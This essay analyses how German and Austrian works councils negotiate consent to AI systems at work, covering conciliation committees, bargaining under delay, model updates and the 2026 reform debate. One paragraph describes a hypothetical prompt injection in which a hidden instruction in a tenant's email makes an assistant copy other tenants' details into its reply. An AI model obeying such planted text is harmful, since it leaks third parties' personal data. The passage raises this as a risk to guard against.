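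Surveillance is the easiest harm to catch, since German works councils have a binding right over it and can discover it by reading a list of settings. Bad scheduling is almost as easy, because people notice at once when a rota gives them three late shifts in a row, but they may need data to prove that the software is at fault. Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas used to choose the order in which they cleaned their rooms, until an app began to choose it for them. They recorded on paper where the app sent them and used the records to map its zigzag routes. Their union also obtained the app's data and found hundreds of cases in which someone had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. The employer then agreed to let the housekeepers choose their own order again. The union could negotiate this because its 2018 contract allowed it to bargain over new technology mid-contract.

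Nearly every agreement addresses unclear responsibility, usually with a clause that puts a human in charge. Such a clause can leave that person with responsibility but no authority if they have no time to check the output or get into trouble for overruling it. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, 2026), based on interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, found the same problem in some of their jobs, where the AI made consequential decisions that the workers then had to explain to the people affected. Grasy's guide therefore includes a section on employees' duty of care and liability. An agreement could provide, for instance, that a caseworker is not to blame for following a recommendation she had no practical means of checking.

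Deskilling is harder to deal with because it happens slowly. A technician who follows the software's diagnosis for three years may no longer be able to make her own, but in the first month she will probably find the software a relief. Telekom's scale at least includes the loss of freedom to decide, at level 2, which leads to an impact assessment. But nobody can measure in advance how much skill people will lose, so the council has little to put in the contract beyond training and a later review.

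Work pressure depends less on the software than on what managers do with the time it saves. In the German logistics company, the council obtained terms that stopped management from raising performance targets through new storage and picking software. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, follows such systems through three phases, in which a company sets its goals, produces the data and then uses them. Doellgast and colleagues point out that the logistics company's employees had no continuing part in running the system, because management and the developer knew so much more about it. The council also had trouble following how the software set each day's tasks.

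In the OECD's employer survey, managers themselves cited inadequate protection of workers' health as a concern. But in a survey of works councils by Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong (2026), many members reported a lighter workload after AI arrived, unlike with other digital technologies. Telekom's council had trouble telling whether AI had made work lighter or harder, because a system that automatically hands out enough work to keep everyone busy can hide that it has taken over some of it.

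The same survey found slightly more jobs after two years, though this early result may not last as the tools improve. Telekom's management has to present its digitalisation goals in advance, which gives the council time to ask for retraining before any jobs are cut. Smaller councils often learn of the plans later. They also have no right under section 87 to block job cuts as such, so a job guarantee usually depends on the employer wanting something else from them.

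Negotiated conditions mostly fail to prevent harm to people outside the company. The quality criteria in Telekom's manifesto include robustness, which could cover some of this harm, but its five levels measure only potential harm to employees. A chatbot that gave customers wrong information about their contracts but recorded nothing about staff could therefore be placed on level 1, where no separate rules apply. Staff are often well placed to notice such errors. In the housing company with the assistant for tenants' emails, the caseworkers would be the first to hear about a missed repair, and they might insist on checking every summary because they take the angry calls. Tenants benefit from this only as long as the mistakes also cause trouble for staff.

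Security flaws are difficult for a different reason. They can harm employees as much as anyone, but employees may not notice them. Suppose a stranger emails the housing company and hides an instruction in the text that makes the assistant copy other tenants' details into its reply. A caseworker reading the message would see nothing odd. IG Metall's decision to allow only Copilot at work reduces the risk of staff pasting confidential text into unapproved tools, but it doesn't address weaknesses in Copilot itself. Finding those takes a specialist who tries to break in.

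Everyone involved can miss rare model misbehaviour. If the assistant does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 emails, a trial with 200 has about a 2 percent chance of showing it. At 40,000 emails a year, it would happen about four times a year. The council could ask for required reporting of such incidents and the right to suspend the system after one. It can't reasonably refuse consent over a possible fault that neither the employer nor the developer knows about, because that would mean refusing every system of this kind.

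### Trading safety for job security

Since representatives can withhold consent for any reason, an employer might obtain it by offering other benefits. A council could give up protection against a dangerous system in return for a bonus or three years without dismissals.

Such bargains exist, although the documented ones don't quite fit the accusation. When logistics and manufacturing companies introduced wearable devices and digital assistants, works councils accepted that the technology would save labour and obtained limits on performance monitoring in return, according to the studies that Haipeter and colleagues review. The councils conceded efficiency, and probably jobs, to protect privacy. In the United States, film and television writers won a rule in 2023 that AI-generated text is not literary material, so studios can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. *Artificial Intelligence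 as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that the agreement left open whether studios may train models on writers' work. The writers secured their income first, but they didn't give up their claims over training in exchange.

Defenders of consent can reply that a trade shows the right to consent has value, since an employer that only has to consult the council has no reason to offer a job guarantee for its signature. If employees know what a system will record and prefer secure jobs to stricter limits on the logs, overruling them in the name of safety would be patronising, because they will live with both the logs and the jobs.

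This reply is convincing only when the people who receive the concessions also bear the harm. In the earlier example of the insurer, the staff would get the guarantee and the bonus, while policyholders would have twice as many claims wrongly rejected. The large concessions show that the council's consent is valuable to the insurer, but not that the deal is good for anyone else. A milder version of the problem can arise within the workforce if a council accepts a scheduler that suits most employees but makes life difficult for the few who care for small children.

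Trades can also go wrong because one side of the bargain is easier to see than the other. Everyone on a council understands a promise of no dismissals until 2029, but a slightly higher chance of a data leak is vague and may never matter, so even conscientious representatives will tend to accept it in return for too little.

The law can exclude some subjects from negotiation. In Austria, a control measure that violates human dignity is unlawful even if the works council has agreed to it. The German Act generally bars works agreements on pay that collective agreements normally set, which limits an employer's ability to offer higher wages in exchange for consent. A consent requirement for the insurer's software could likewise fix a maximum rate of wrongly rejected claims before the negotiations begin, or leave that figure to the policyholders' panel. The staff could still give up stricter limits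 on their own logs in exchange for a job guarantee, but they could not accept a higher error rate on the customers' behalf.

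## Settling a refusal

When a German works council refuses an AI system, the employer can ask a conciliation committee to decide in the council's place. The legal publisher Haufe describes the committee as an in-house body that the two sides form for a particular dispute. Its ruling takes effect like a works agreement, so a council that keeps refusing may be bound by terms it never accepted.

### From failed talks to a ruling

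Suppose the insurer wants software to decide small claims, and its works council refuses because the software passes difficult cases back to employees and times how long they take. The two sides must first negotiate seriously. If that fails, either can call in the committee, even if the other objects.

The insurer and the council then need a chair and an equal number of members for each side. The chair is usually a serving or retired labour judge, and two or three members a side are common. If the two sides cannot agree on these, a single judge at the labour court decides, normally within two weeks and at most within four. The judge may reject the request only if the committee obviously has no power over the dispute. AuA's *Die Einigungsstelle* (2025), an article in a labour law journal, describes a Berlin case in which an employer wanted to fill future vacancies through a contractor from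 the same corporate group. The court found that this was obviously not an "operational change". A judge would be very unlikely to reject a request about software that times employees on this ground. The losing side can still appeal to the regional labour court, which takes more weeks.

The committee meets in private. The chair hears both sides, often talks to each separately, and looks for a compromise. The committee can also question the administrator who runs the software, or call an expert. If the two sides still disagree, the committee votes. The chair abstains from the first vote, which will usually end in a tie. After further discussion, the committee votes again, and this time the chair votes too and can break the tie.

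Each side therefore has to persuade only one person, which rewards moderate proposals. If the council insists that the insurer give up the software altogether, the chair may well vote for the insurer's draft. The council has a better chance if it demands that managers see times only for groups of at least five. Staying away doesn't help either side, because the chair and the members who attend can then decide without the others.

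The Act requires the committee to consider the interests of both the company and the employees concerned. A side that thinks the committee has overstepped its discretion has two weeks to go to court, though it can raise other legal errors later. The court can annul the ruling but cannot replace it with its own. In a Hamburg case, Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 23/25*, neither side could be sure for more than two years that the committee's ruling would stand. The committee ruled in April 2023, and the labour court decided in September. In April 2025 the regional court forbade the employer to carry out the ruling, and the Federal Labour Court later lifted that ban.

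Some disputes that reach a court end in agreement. Arbeitsgericht Hannover's *Beschluss 83 GRa 1/26* (2026) records a settlement in a case that a works council had brought. In the first clause, the council consents to a software module on vehicle condition, which the employer may introduce from 1 May 2026.

A German council can thus delay a system and make the employer justify it to a neutral chair, but it has no final veto. In Austria, refusal is final if a control system affects human dignity, so the employer has to change the system or do without it. Unless the Austrian agreement sets a term, either side can also end it at any time without notice, so the council can withdraw its consent later. In Germany, the old terms continue until new ones replace them. An Austrian employer's best option may often be a less intrusive system, such as a card reader instead of a fingerprint scanner, because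 a conciliation board can rule on many such systems.

### How long it takes and what it costs

Court statistics don't cover conciliation committees, so nobody knows how long the average one takes. The nearest official figures are for the labour courts of North Rhine-Westphalia. Justiz NRW's *Dauer der Verfahren* (2026) shows that the procedure used for disputes between employers and works councils took 4.2 months on average in 2021, up from 3.6 months in 2015. The courts closed 29 percent of these cases within a month, but almost 6 percent took more than a year. The cases include both requests to appoint a committee chair and challenges to committee rulings, so the average is a poor guide to how long either takes.

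Negotiations before a committee meets can take longer than the committee's proceedings. According to *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection*, an article by the law firm GÖRG, negotiations over new software typically take several months. Six months from the breakdown of talks to a ruling is plausible, but it is a guess.

The employer pays for the committee, including the chair's fee and the fees of any outside members the council appoints. Members who work for the company get no fee. In a survey of 338 companies by IW, an economic institute close to employers, applying the Works Constitution Act cost €650 per employee a year, of which €60 went on conciliation committees. BDA (2021), a brochure from the national employers' confederation, reproduces these figures. For a company with 400 employees, €60 a head would come to €24,000 a year, but delaying a large software project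 could easily cost more.

### The Hesse ruling on data protection

The committee can impose terms only where the council has an enforceable right of consent. On 5 December 2024, the Regional Labour Court of Hesse therefore had to decide whether that right extends to data protection, in a dispute over HCM People Engine, a system for managing staff data.

According to Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025), a conciliation committee's ruling on the system covered the software's functions and the conditions under which the employer could use log data to monitor performance and behaviour. The ruling also included some data protection rules, but not a comprehensive set. The works council went to court because it considered these rules inadequate, particularly for data processed in the United States. It lost at the labour court in Fulda and again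 in Hesse.

The regional court reasoned that section 87 gives the council a right of consent only where a statute does not already settle the matter, and that data protection law already sets the employer's duties. The council may monitor whether the employer complies and may demand information. The two sides may agree on more specific rules, but the council cannot force such rules on the employer through the committee.

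The decision matters because, according to GÖRG, employers and councils usually argue about data protection when new software is introduced. A council can refuse to sign until the employer promises to keep all data in Europe, but an employer that waits for a ruling probably won't have to make that promise. A ban on team leaders opening the log is different because it limits monitoring. A council with an expert will therefore try to phrase its demands as limits on monitoring, which works for access rights but barely for server location.

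Employees keep their protection under data protection law, and the employer must still be able to show that its processing is lawful. But the council loses the power to have the details settled before the launch. Simmons & Simmons, who advise employers and welcome the decision, say it is not yet clear whether other regional courts will follow it.

### Bargaining under delay

Delay gives a council bargaining power even when it would lose before the committee. Suppose, using invented figures, that each month without the claims software costs the insurer €50,000 in lost savings and a ruling would take six months. Waiting would then cost €300,000, so even if the insurer were certain to win, it would gain by accepting any condition that costs less than that, whatever the condition's merit.

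The council could make any of three demands, each costing the insurer €250,000:

- An extra day of holiday for all staff, which has nothing to do with the software.
- A rebuilt version of the software that no longer records individual working times.
- A human check of every claim the software rejects, to protect customers from mistakes.

The insurer would do better to accept any one of them than to wait six months. The BDA complains that councils add unrelated subjects to negotiations, but it describes these as isolated cases.

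Suppose the law limits the whole procedure to two months. Waiting then costs only €100,000, so an insurer that is certain to win will refuse the extra holiday. It would also refuse the other two demands if it were equally certain of winning those, so the limit weakens justified demands as well as unjustified ones.

The committee can separate justified conditions from unjustified ones if it is more likely to impose the justified ones. An employer that expects to lose has less reason to wait for the committee's decision, because it would pay for both the delay and the condition. If the delay costs *D*, the condition costs *c* and the committee would impose it with probability *p*, waiting costs *D* + *pc* on average. The employer gains by accepting at once if *c* is less than *D* ÷ (1 − *p*). This ignores fees and assumes the condition costs the same now or later.

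| Chance that the committee imposes the condition | Most the insurer would pay to avoid six months' delay | Most it would pay to avoid two months' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| 50 percent | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| 80 percent | €1,500,000 | €500,000 |

If the committee has an 80 percent chance of ordering the rebuilt software, the insurer will still agree to it under a two-month limit. The demand for the holiday fails, as it should, but so does the demand for a check of rejected claims. The committee has no power to protect customers, so there is almost no chance that it will impose the check. The demand about the data's location also fails if other courts follow the Hesse decision. A time limit therefore favours demands within the committee's powers, which are not always the most justified ones.

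A shorter procedure can also make the committee's rulings worse. If its expert has no time to test the software, the chance that the committee orders a rebuild might fall from 80 to 40 percent. The insurer would then pay at most about €167,000 to avoid the two months, and the council would lose on a justified demand.

A final veto gives its holder much more bargaining power, because the insurer has no ruling to wait for. If the claims software were worth €2 million to the insurer over its lifetime, the insurer would gain by accepting any condition that cost less than that. This may be another reason Austria reserves its veto for so few systems.

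The calculation gives the most an employer should be willing to concede, but real councils have reasons to ask for less. Employees may want the tool or fear for their jobs if the company loses orders, and the council will have to negotiate with the same managers again soon. Actual agreements may therefore involve far smaller concessions.

### The dispute over time limits

German employers want to reduce this power with deadlines. In September 2026 the labour law section of the German Jurists' Conference debated whether the Works Constitution Act needs an update. The programme, *Kooperativ, flexibel, digital* (Deutscher Juristentag, 2026), lists long committee proceedings among employers' frequent complaints. It also notes that unions want stronger rights on data protection, which could close the gap the Hesse court found.

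Employers' associations have made several proposals. *Flexibilisierung der Personalarbeit* (2026), by the Bavarian business association vbw, calls for a three-month limit on procedures for matters that need consent. *Modernisierung der betrieblichen Mitbestimmung* (2026), by Südwesttextil, the textile employers' association in south-west Germany, contains draft wording for the Act that would require councils to give relevant reasons for a refusal and cap the combined fees of the chair and members at €20,000. In September, according to the news agency dpa, the BDA also asked for deadlines and for employers to be allowed to decide alone in particularly urgent cases.

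BDA's *Belastungsmoratorium umsetzen* (2021) recalls with approval a precedent in German law, a three-month limit on talks that was in force from 1996 to 1998 and included any time before the conciliation committee. The limit applied only to talks on a reconciliation of interests before a major change such as closing a plant, where the council has no right of consent, and never to monitoring technology. After three months, an employer had negotiated for long enough to go ahead without owing compensation.

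| Rule or proposal | Limit | What happens when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Law of 1996 to 1998, for reconciliation of interests | Two months, or up to three with a committee | The employer could go ahead without owing compensation |
| vbw, for matters that need consent | Three months | The employer may go ahead provisionally, and the council may go to court |
| Südwesttextil, for section 87 | Two weeks for the council's first reply, and three months for the committee once it starts work | The draft wording names no consequence |
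| BDA, for urgent cases | None | The employer may decide provisionally without consent or a ruling |

Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government introduced the old limit. The Social Democrats and Greens repealed it soon after winning the 1998 election, along with other changes that had weakened employees' rights. The repeal had more to do with the new majority than with evidence about how the limit had worked. The vbw now wants to bring back almost the same rule for reconciliation of interests.

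Political pressure comes from state governments as well as employers. In *Drucksache 239/25 (Beschluss)* (2025), the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, called for a comprehensive reform that would strengthen works councils. The federal government has promised faster software introductions, but Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Kritik an Schweitzers Reformplänen für Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) lists no deadlines for councils or committees among the contents of the government's November draft law.

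IG Metall rejected the employers' demands the day after they became public. André Arenz, who is responsible for co-determination on the union's board, threatened bitter resistance and argued that companies with co-determination do better work and are better prepared for the future, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall*. Even if he is right, the complaint that committees are slow could still be valid.

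A better reply is that employers cause part of the delay by informing councils too late. In the example, the insurer loses €50,000 a month only once the software is ready for use. If it calls in the committee four months before the planned launch, a six-month procedure delays the software by two months and costs €100,000, the same as under a two-month limit. This reduces the council's bargaining power without any change in the law, and the committee still has six months to examine the software.

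This reply does not cover every case, because an employer cannot give early notice of an urgent security fix and may not know in time which features a supplier will add. Nobody has measured how much of the delay in real disputes comes from late information and how much from councils that take too long. A deadline that starts only once the employer has delivered a complete file would address both problems, since it would limit the council's time and an employer that left out the list of logs would extend its own wait.

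### Deemed consent, provisional use and fast rulings

Deemed consent, the rule that silence counts as agreement after a deadline, already applies to hiring in Germany. It works well when a council doesn't answer, but it doesn't settle a refusal. Südwesttextil proposes giving councils two weeks for a first reasoned reply, but a council could meet that deadline with a short letter objecting to the logs, and the two sides would still be deadlocked.

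Deemed consent also gives employers a reason to submit many systems at once. A council whose members do most of its work alongside their normal jobs could probably assess one scheduler in two weeks, but not ten systems that arrive on the same day. It would have to refuse some of them to gain time. The rules could let the council extend the deadline once, or limit how many systems can be under review at the same time.

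Provisional use lets the employer start using the system before the dispute is over. Delay then does the employer almost no harm, which removes most of its reason to compromise. The employer may even benefit from a slow procedure, like the San Francisco police, who could keep using their surveillance devices during the city's review. The ruling may also come too late to undo the effects. The insurer could delete the records of employees' times, but it could not easily restore a claims department that it had meanwhile dissolved.

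When a German employer urgently needs to fill a post, it can do so provisionally against the works council's objection, but it must then apply to the labour court within three days. The vbw would instead require the council to go to court, both over hiring and over matters such as working hours. Employees would then have to work with a system their council had refused until the council won its case, and council members would have to find the time to bring one.

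Provisional use is easier to defend for steps the employer can reverse. The insurer could run the claims software for two months with its timing function off and an employee deciding every case. Permission should lapse on a fixed date unless the council or the committee extends it, because otherwise the employer has an incentive to prolong the trial. A few days of provisional use might be enough for urgent security fixes.

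Having experts rule quickly shortens the delay while still settling the dispute on its merits. Under British construction law, an adjudicator normally decides a dispute within 28 days, and the parties must follow the decision until a court or arbitrator rules otherwise. German employers and councils could already set up something similar, since the Act lets them agree on a standing conciliation committee. They could reserve a monthly hearing date and choose the chair and a technical expert in advance, so that they wouldn't have to argue over appointments during a dispute.

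In the insurer's case, if a competent panel ruled within two months, the council would have a strong chance of getting the software rebuilt and almost no chance of getting the extra holiday. A software expert can establish what the system records, but deciding how much monitoring is reasonable also requires someone who knows the work. The panel would also need the authority to rule on harm to customers, or the check of rejected claims would still fail. It would need documents too, and a supplier could make it miss any deadline by refusing to explain the logs. If that happened, the panel could allow only the functions it had been able to examine and keep the rest switched off.

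## Keeping consent valid when the system changes

Suppose the housing company's works council agrees in March to the assistant that summarises tenants' emails and drafts replies. In April the vendor replaces the model behind it. In June the assistant gains a tool that searches the company's files, and by September it sends routine replies and books plumbers without waiting for a caseworker. The works agreement still describes the assistant as it was in March. The company itself has installed nothing since then, and its managers may not have noticed the changes.

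Older software caused less trouble because the employer had to buy and install each new version, usually every few years, and the council could ask then what had changed. A hosted model runs on the supplier's servers, where the supplier can change it overnight for all its customers. Sometimes the customer still has to turn the change on, as company administrators did when Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot in September 2025. Without such a switch, a rule that forbids the employer to introduce a system without consent is hard to apply, because the employer hasn't introduced anything.

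The changes in the example weaken the agreement in different ways. The new model makes the company's trial results out of date. The search tool gives the assistant information that the council never discussed. Letting the assistant send replies and book repairs itself removes the caseworker who could catch its mistakes, and the council may have agreed only because of that safeguard.

### When an update needs new consent

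Section 87 of the German Act doesn't mention updates, but no. 6 covers the use of monitoring technology as well as its introduction, so consent at launch doesn't cover every later change. The courts' suitability test suggests that an update probably needs new consent if it lets the employer learn something about employees' behaviour or performance that the approved version did not reveal. For example, a new count of drafts per caseworker would meet this condition, but a security fix would not. There seems to be no leading judgment on the cases in between.

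A new model with the same logs is one of those cases. The employer can argue that it collects no more data than before, and the council can answer that a better model extracts more information from the same data. If the old model could only summarise a mailbox and the new one can identify caseworkers who sound impatient, the assistant has become more suitable for monitoring. The council's argument fits the case law well, but it would require consent for nearly every improvement to a model, which is probably more than any council could handle.

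A narrower approach starts from the assistant's purpose. In a February lecture, *Rechtspolitische Vorschläge zur Weiterentwicklung des BetrVG*, Benecke (2026), a law professor in Augsburg, said co-determination covers an AI system's specific purpose and whether and how far that purpose can be changed, but not the choice of provider or the basic decision to use AI. On this reading, the housing company's council could not object to a different supplier's model as such, but it could insist that the assistant deal only with tenants' emails. The employer's freedom over the basic decision is also limited, since Benecke thinks a company can hardly use AI with any monitoring function without a works agreement.

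An update that takes over people's work may fall under section 111 of the Act, which requires the employer to negotiate over "operational changes" but not to obtain consent. The change must be substantial, and the number of employees affected is one sign that it is. According to Benecke, most scholars think that introducing AI regularly meets this test, but they disagree about whether an update ever can. Benecke would judge an update by its nature and effect, which seems right. If the September version of the assistant handles half of all repair requests on its own, it matters more to the caseworkers than the launch did.

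European lawmakers have started to address system changes explicitly. Gehrmann and colleagues report that the EU's directive on platform work extends information and consultation to decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in the use of automated monitoring or decision-making systems. The European Parliament's request of December 2025 would require consultation before an employer updates a system that directly affects pay, evaluation, working conditions, the allocation of tasks or working time. Both rules depend on how a change affects workers, which is a more useful test than whether it counts as a new product. Neither gives workers a right to refuse, and the directive's wording may not cover a change that the supplier makes without a decision by the employer.

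### Constantly updated office software

German companies had to deal with constant software updates before they had AI assistants, because Microsoft delivers its office package as a cloud service and keeps adding to it. In March 2022 the Federal Labour Court ruled in a dispute about Office 365 that the company-wide works council, not the council at each site, was responsible for negotiating its use. A central administration could monitor employees at every site, so the rules had to be uniform. A company with many sites can therefore negotiate once rather than separately at each site.

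Employers would like to reduce the number of negotiations further. Gehrmann and colleagues write that it is decisive for companies that co-determination applies to a single central platform, such as Office 365, and not to every application on it. Negotiating once for the whole platform makes sense for settings that the applications share, such as who can open the logs and when the company deletes them. But an application added later may do something entirely new. Copilot was added to a package that many companies already had agreements on, and an agreement on email and calendars would have been a poor basis for approving it.

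Companies therefore need a way to handle additions individually. A company without a procedure like Deutsche Telekom's could agree to keep new functions switched off until the IT department has reviewed the supplier's announcements and sent the council a list. This works for functions that can be switched off, but suppliers rarely let customers keep the old model while they review the announcement of a new one.

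### Agreements on categories of use

An agreement that names a product can be out of date within months. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), which announces Brenscheidt's toolkit, recommends writing agreements to cover categories of use, because companies replace their tools and the rules should outlast them. The housing company's agreement would then cover "drafting replies to tenants, which a caseworker checks and sends". It would still apply if the vendor changed the model, but it would not cover the assistant sending replies itself.

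Such categories usually belong in a framework agreement. In their model for one, Gehrmann and colleagues would also settle the procedure in advance: which documents the council receives and when, how long it has to respond, and what happens if the two sides disagree. The employer describes each new system in a standard profile that covers its purpose, how it works, the data it processes and its expected effects. The profile also contains a provisional risk class, which determines who must approve the system:

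- Green systems, with minimal risk, need only a notice to the council.
- Yellow systems, with limited risk, need approval from a special AI committee.
- Red systems, with high risk, need approval from the company-wide works council.

The guide also suggests a fast track for some systems and trial phases that start automatically. It presents a risk scoring system as a way to focus on the important questions, not to cut the council's rights. For green systems, however, the council in effect gives up its consent in return for a right to information. That is reasonable if a green system stays harmless, but an update can change that. If a translation tool starts scoring how well each employee writes English, it should move from green to red, but someone has to notice the change for that to happen.

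A framework agreement is also less secure than an agreement on a single monitoring system. As Gehrmann and colleagues point out, neither side can force the other to sign one that covers AI in general. Terms on subjects a conciliation committee couldn't rule on don't automatically continue after notice of termination. An employer could therefore end some of its promises within three months unless the agreement says otherwise. The council could end the fast track in the same way, which gives the employer some reason to keep its promises.

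General-purpose models make the categories difficult to write. The same assistant can write a letter to a tenant and a warning to an employee, and "drafting texts" covers both. "Summarising meetings", which sounds harmless, also covers a summary that lists who contributed least. A useful category therefore names the task, the people the output is about, and the decision it may influence. If the agreement also forbids everything it doesn't list, as IG Metall's guide for works councils suggests, a new ability needs approval before anyone may use it. Employees will then have to wait for the council to review many harmless functions before they can use them.

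### Sorting changes into classes

A framework agreement can classify changes to systems as well as the systems themselves. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest exempting insignificant changes, such as bug fixes, and setting criteria for changes that require the council's involvement again. The agreement could also add a middle class of notifiable changes. The employer would then record minor changes for later inspection, announce notifiable ones in advance and seek consent for the rest. If the council objected to a notifiable change within, say, ten working days, that change would need consent too.

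| Change to the housing company's assistant | New consent under no. 6? | Class under a broader agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of a security flaw | No | Minor |
| New model with similar test results and the same logs | Uncertain | Notifiable |
| New model that overlooks more urgent repairs | Uncertain | Consent |
| Count of drafts per caseworker | Yes | Consent |
| Search tool that can open staff records | Yes, if they reveal behaviour or performance | Consent |
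| Replies sent without a caseworker | Only if the change also reveals something about staff | Consent |

The table shows why a council might want an agreement that gives it broader rights than the law does. Some of the most serious changes for tenants and caseworkers reveal nothing new about employees, so the council may have no right to stop them unless the employer has promised to ask for its consent.

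The employer usually sorts the changes into classes, and it saves time whenever it puts a change in a lower class. It may also know only what the supplier has announced, and "better insights for team leaders" could mean a clearer chart or a ranking of employees. Asking the supplier to sort the changes wouldn't help much, because the supplier wants its customers to accept updates quickly. A council member or the council's expert should at least see the full list of changes.

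Small changes can also add up. Suppose the assistant at first only suggests a plumber, the next version also fills in the order form, and the one after that submits the form after ten minutes unless someone objects. Each change looks minor compared with the one before, but together they move the decision from the caseworker to the software. The agreement should therefore require every change to be compared with the version the council approved, not with the previous version.

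Medical regulation has a stricter version of the same idea. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorises an AI-based medical device, it can also authorise a plan for future changes to the device. The plan describes what the manufacturer intends to change, how it will test each change and what results the change must achieve. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan might suit a shift scheduler, whose supplier can say which rules it will adjust. It might be harder to write one for a general assistant, because the supplier often can't say what next year's model will be able to do.

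### How many changes a committee can review

Suppose a company uses 60 AI products and each one changes every month, for a total of 720 changes a year. The works council's IT committee meets 22 times a year and can properly review five changes at each meeting, so it can review 110 a year, or about 15 percent. If every change needed consent, the company would have to go without most updates, or the committee would start approving lists it hadn't read.

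Sorting the changes can bring the committee's workload within its capacity, but it also produces mistakes. If a tenth of the changes are classed as material, meaning that they need consent, the committee has 72 to review and room for 38 more. But if 5 percent of the other 648 are misclassified, about 32 material changes take effect without the committee seeing them. Even if all 72 were classified correctly, the committee would miss nearly a third of the 104 changes it should have reviewed. More meetings would not help, because the committee already has time for all 104.

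The committee could use its 38 free places to check a random sample of the changes it would otherwise never see. On average, it would find only two of the 32 mistakes, so the sample would be a poor way to catch individual errors. However, it would have an 86 percent chance of finding at least one, and if it found five, the true error rate would probably be higher than 5 percent. This makes the sample a fairly good way to check whether the employer's sorting deserves trust. The agreement could attach a consequence to the result, such as sending every notifiable change to the committee for six months if the sample contains more than three mistakes.

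These figures are invented, and they leave the committee little spare capacity. If each product changed twice a month, the tenth of changes that are material would alone come to 144 a year, more than the committee could review. Grouping products that share a model helps a little. If 15 of the 60 products run on the same model, the committee can question the supplier about a new version once for all 15. It must still ask what the new version does in each product, because a model that writes more confidently may be welcome in a translation tool and dangerous in one that assesses job applicants.

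An expert who already knows the products could take over some of this work. Benecke thinks works councils suffer more from a lack of expertise than a lack of rights, and proposes strengthening their access to a standing expert, which currently depends on the employer's agreement. Gehrmann and colleagues mention a daily rate of €833, which the documents accompanying the 2021 reform give as a guide for negotiations. At that rate, one day a month would cost about €10,000 a year. An expert couldn't test 60 products in a day, but might be able to read 60 lists of changes and pick out the suspicious ones.

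### Fixed versions, expiry dates and the right to suspend

The parties can avoid part of the problem by preventing changes. Companies that buy access to a model directly can often choose a particular version and keep it. The housing company's vendor sends each request to whichever version is cheapest, so the company would have to require a fixed version in the contract. Its trial results would then stay meaningful, and each replacement would happen on a known date.

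Fixing the model version works only temporarily, because suppliers withdraw old models, sometimes after about a year. If the council then refuses the successor, the company loses the whole assistant. An old version can also contain security flaws that the supplier has corrected only in newer ones. Even if the model stays the same, the rest of the product can change, including the vendor's instructions to the model and the tools it can use, so the September change in the example might not need a new model.

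A fixed version does give the company time to compare the old model with the new one. In the housing company's trial, 9 of 200 summaries left out something important. If the new model failed on 15 of 200, the company could not be sure that it was worse, because a difference of that size can easily arise by chance. To detect a rise from 4.5 to 7.5 percent reliably, it would need about 1,000 emails for each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions summarised the same emails. A contract that guaranteed three months' notice before a model was withdrawn would make such a test possible, although a company with 400 employees may not have the staff to read 2,000 summaries.

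An expiry date deals with changes that nobody noticed. For example, the council consents for a year, and the two sides evaluate the system before they renew it. In a German works agreement, the parties should state expressly that permission to use the system ends on that date, because old terms on monitoring can otherwise continue. The employer then needs the renewal, so it has a reason to supply information on time. But the council can hardly refuse if the employer has meanwhile cut the jobs of the people who used to do the work.

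Renewals also take up meetings. If the 60 products in the example needed renewal every year, the committee would have 132 items a year, including the 72 material changes, but could review only 110. If consent lasted two years, it would have 102. The company could make better use of the committee's time by setting a shorter period for systems that rank or assess people than for translation tools.

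If a system starts to do harm before the expiry date, a right to suspend lets the council, or a joint committee, have a function switched off until the two sides have examined it. Employers will fear that a council could use this right to put pressure on them in an unrelated dispute. The agreement can limit this risk by listing the permitted reasons, such as a new log or an action that no human approved, and by ending the suspension after ten working days unless the joint committee extends it. The company also has to be able to manage without the function. It can switch off the automatic booking of plumbers if caseworkers still have the plumbers' phone numbers, but a scheduler that produces the only rota for a hospital ward needs a replacement before anyone can suspend it.

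### Joint review of logs

A supplier's announcements describe the changes it intended to make, while logs can show what the system does, including unannounced changes and uses that employees have found for themselves. A joint committee could review the logs every quarter and compare the assistant's actions with the purposes in the agreement.

Random sampling works best for frequent problems. If one action in a hundred falls outside the agreement, a random sample of 100 actions has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such action, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. To find an action that occurs once in 10,000, the committee would need an automatic search, which requires knowing what to look for. The committee would probably learn more from a list of all the tools the assistant used in the past month, with the number of times it used each, than from reading individual entries,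 because a tool that was not on the previous month's list is easy to spot.

An assistant's logs are also records of the employees who use it, so a review meant to protect them could become a form of monitoring. The housing company could replace caseworkers' names with changing numbers, as Boliden does for its miners' location data, and forbid the use of anything found in the review for disciplinary purposes. Gehrmann and colleagues report that in June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that employers and councils cannot validly agree to keep evidence out of court, so such a ban would offer only limited protection. Withholding names from the reviewers would leave less evidence to misuse.

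A review takes place after the event, when some of the data may be missing. If the vendor keeps the record of the model's actions on its own servers, the committee sees only what the vendor chooses to export. The company should ask for these records when it signs the contract. The council could refuse consent to any function that acts by itself but leaves no record the company can read.

### The German reform dispute of 2026

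Updates have become a political issue in Germany because employers consider the current procedure too slow for handling them. In point 20 of its programme of 2 July 2026, the governing coalition promised to speed up the introduction of software, expressly including updates. The federal government mentions the law on works councils as one place for new rules, but does not say whether the council should decide on fewer matters or decide faster.

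Both readings are compatible with the promise to respect co-determination. A law could exempt only security fixes, which would not affect anything a council cares about, or it could exempt all updates, which would let employers add monitoring functions one at a time. In *German Government Reform Package* (2026), written from the employer's perspective a few days after the announcement, the law firm Orrick expected practical relief for large digital projects and read the plan as leaving the councils' rights fundamentally intact. It added that concrete bills were still pending and that implementation was likely only in the medium term.

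The same programme has a much more specific rule for public authorities. Under point 27, an application to a federal authority will normally count as approved four months after the complete documents arrive, unless the authority announces a special need to examine it. The coalition did not propose this for works councils. A four-month period would be of little use to an employer whose software changes every month, and a much shorter one would force a council to object as a precaution.

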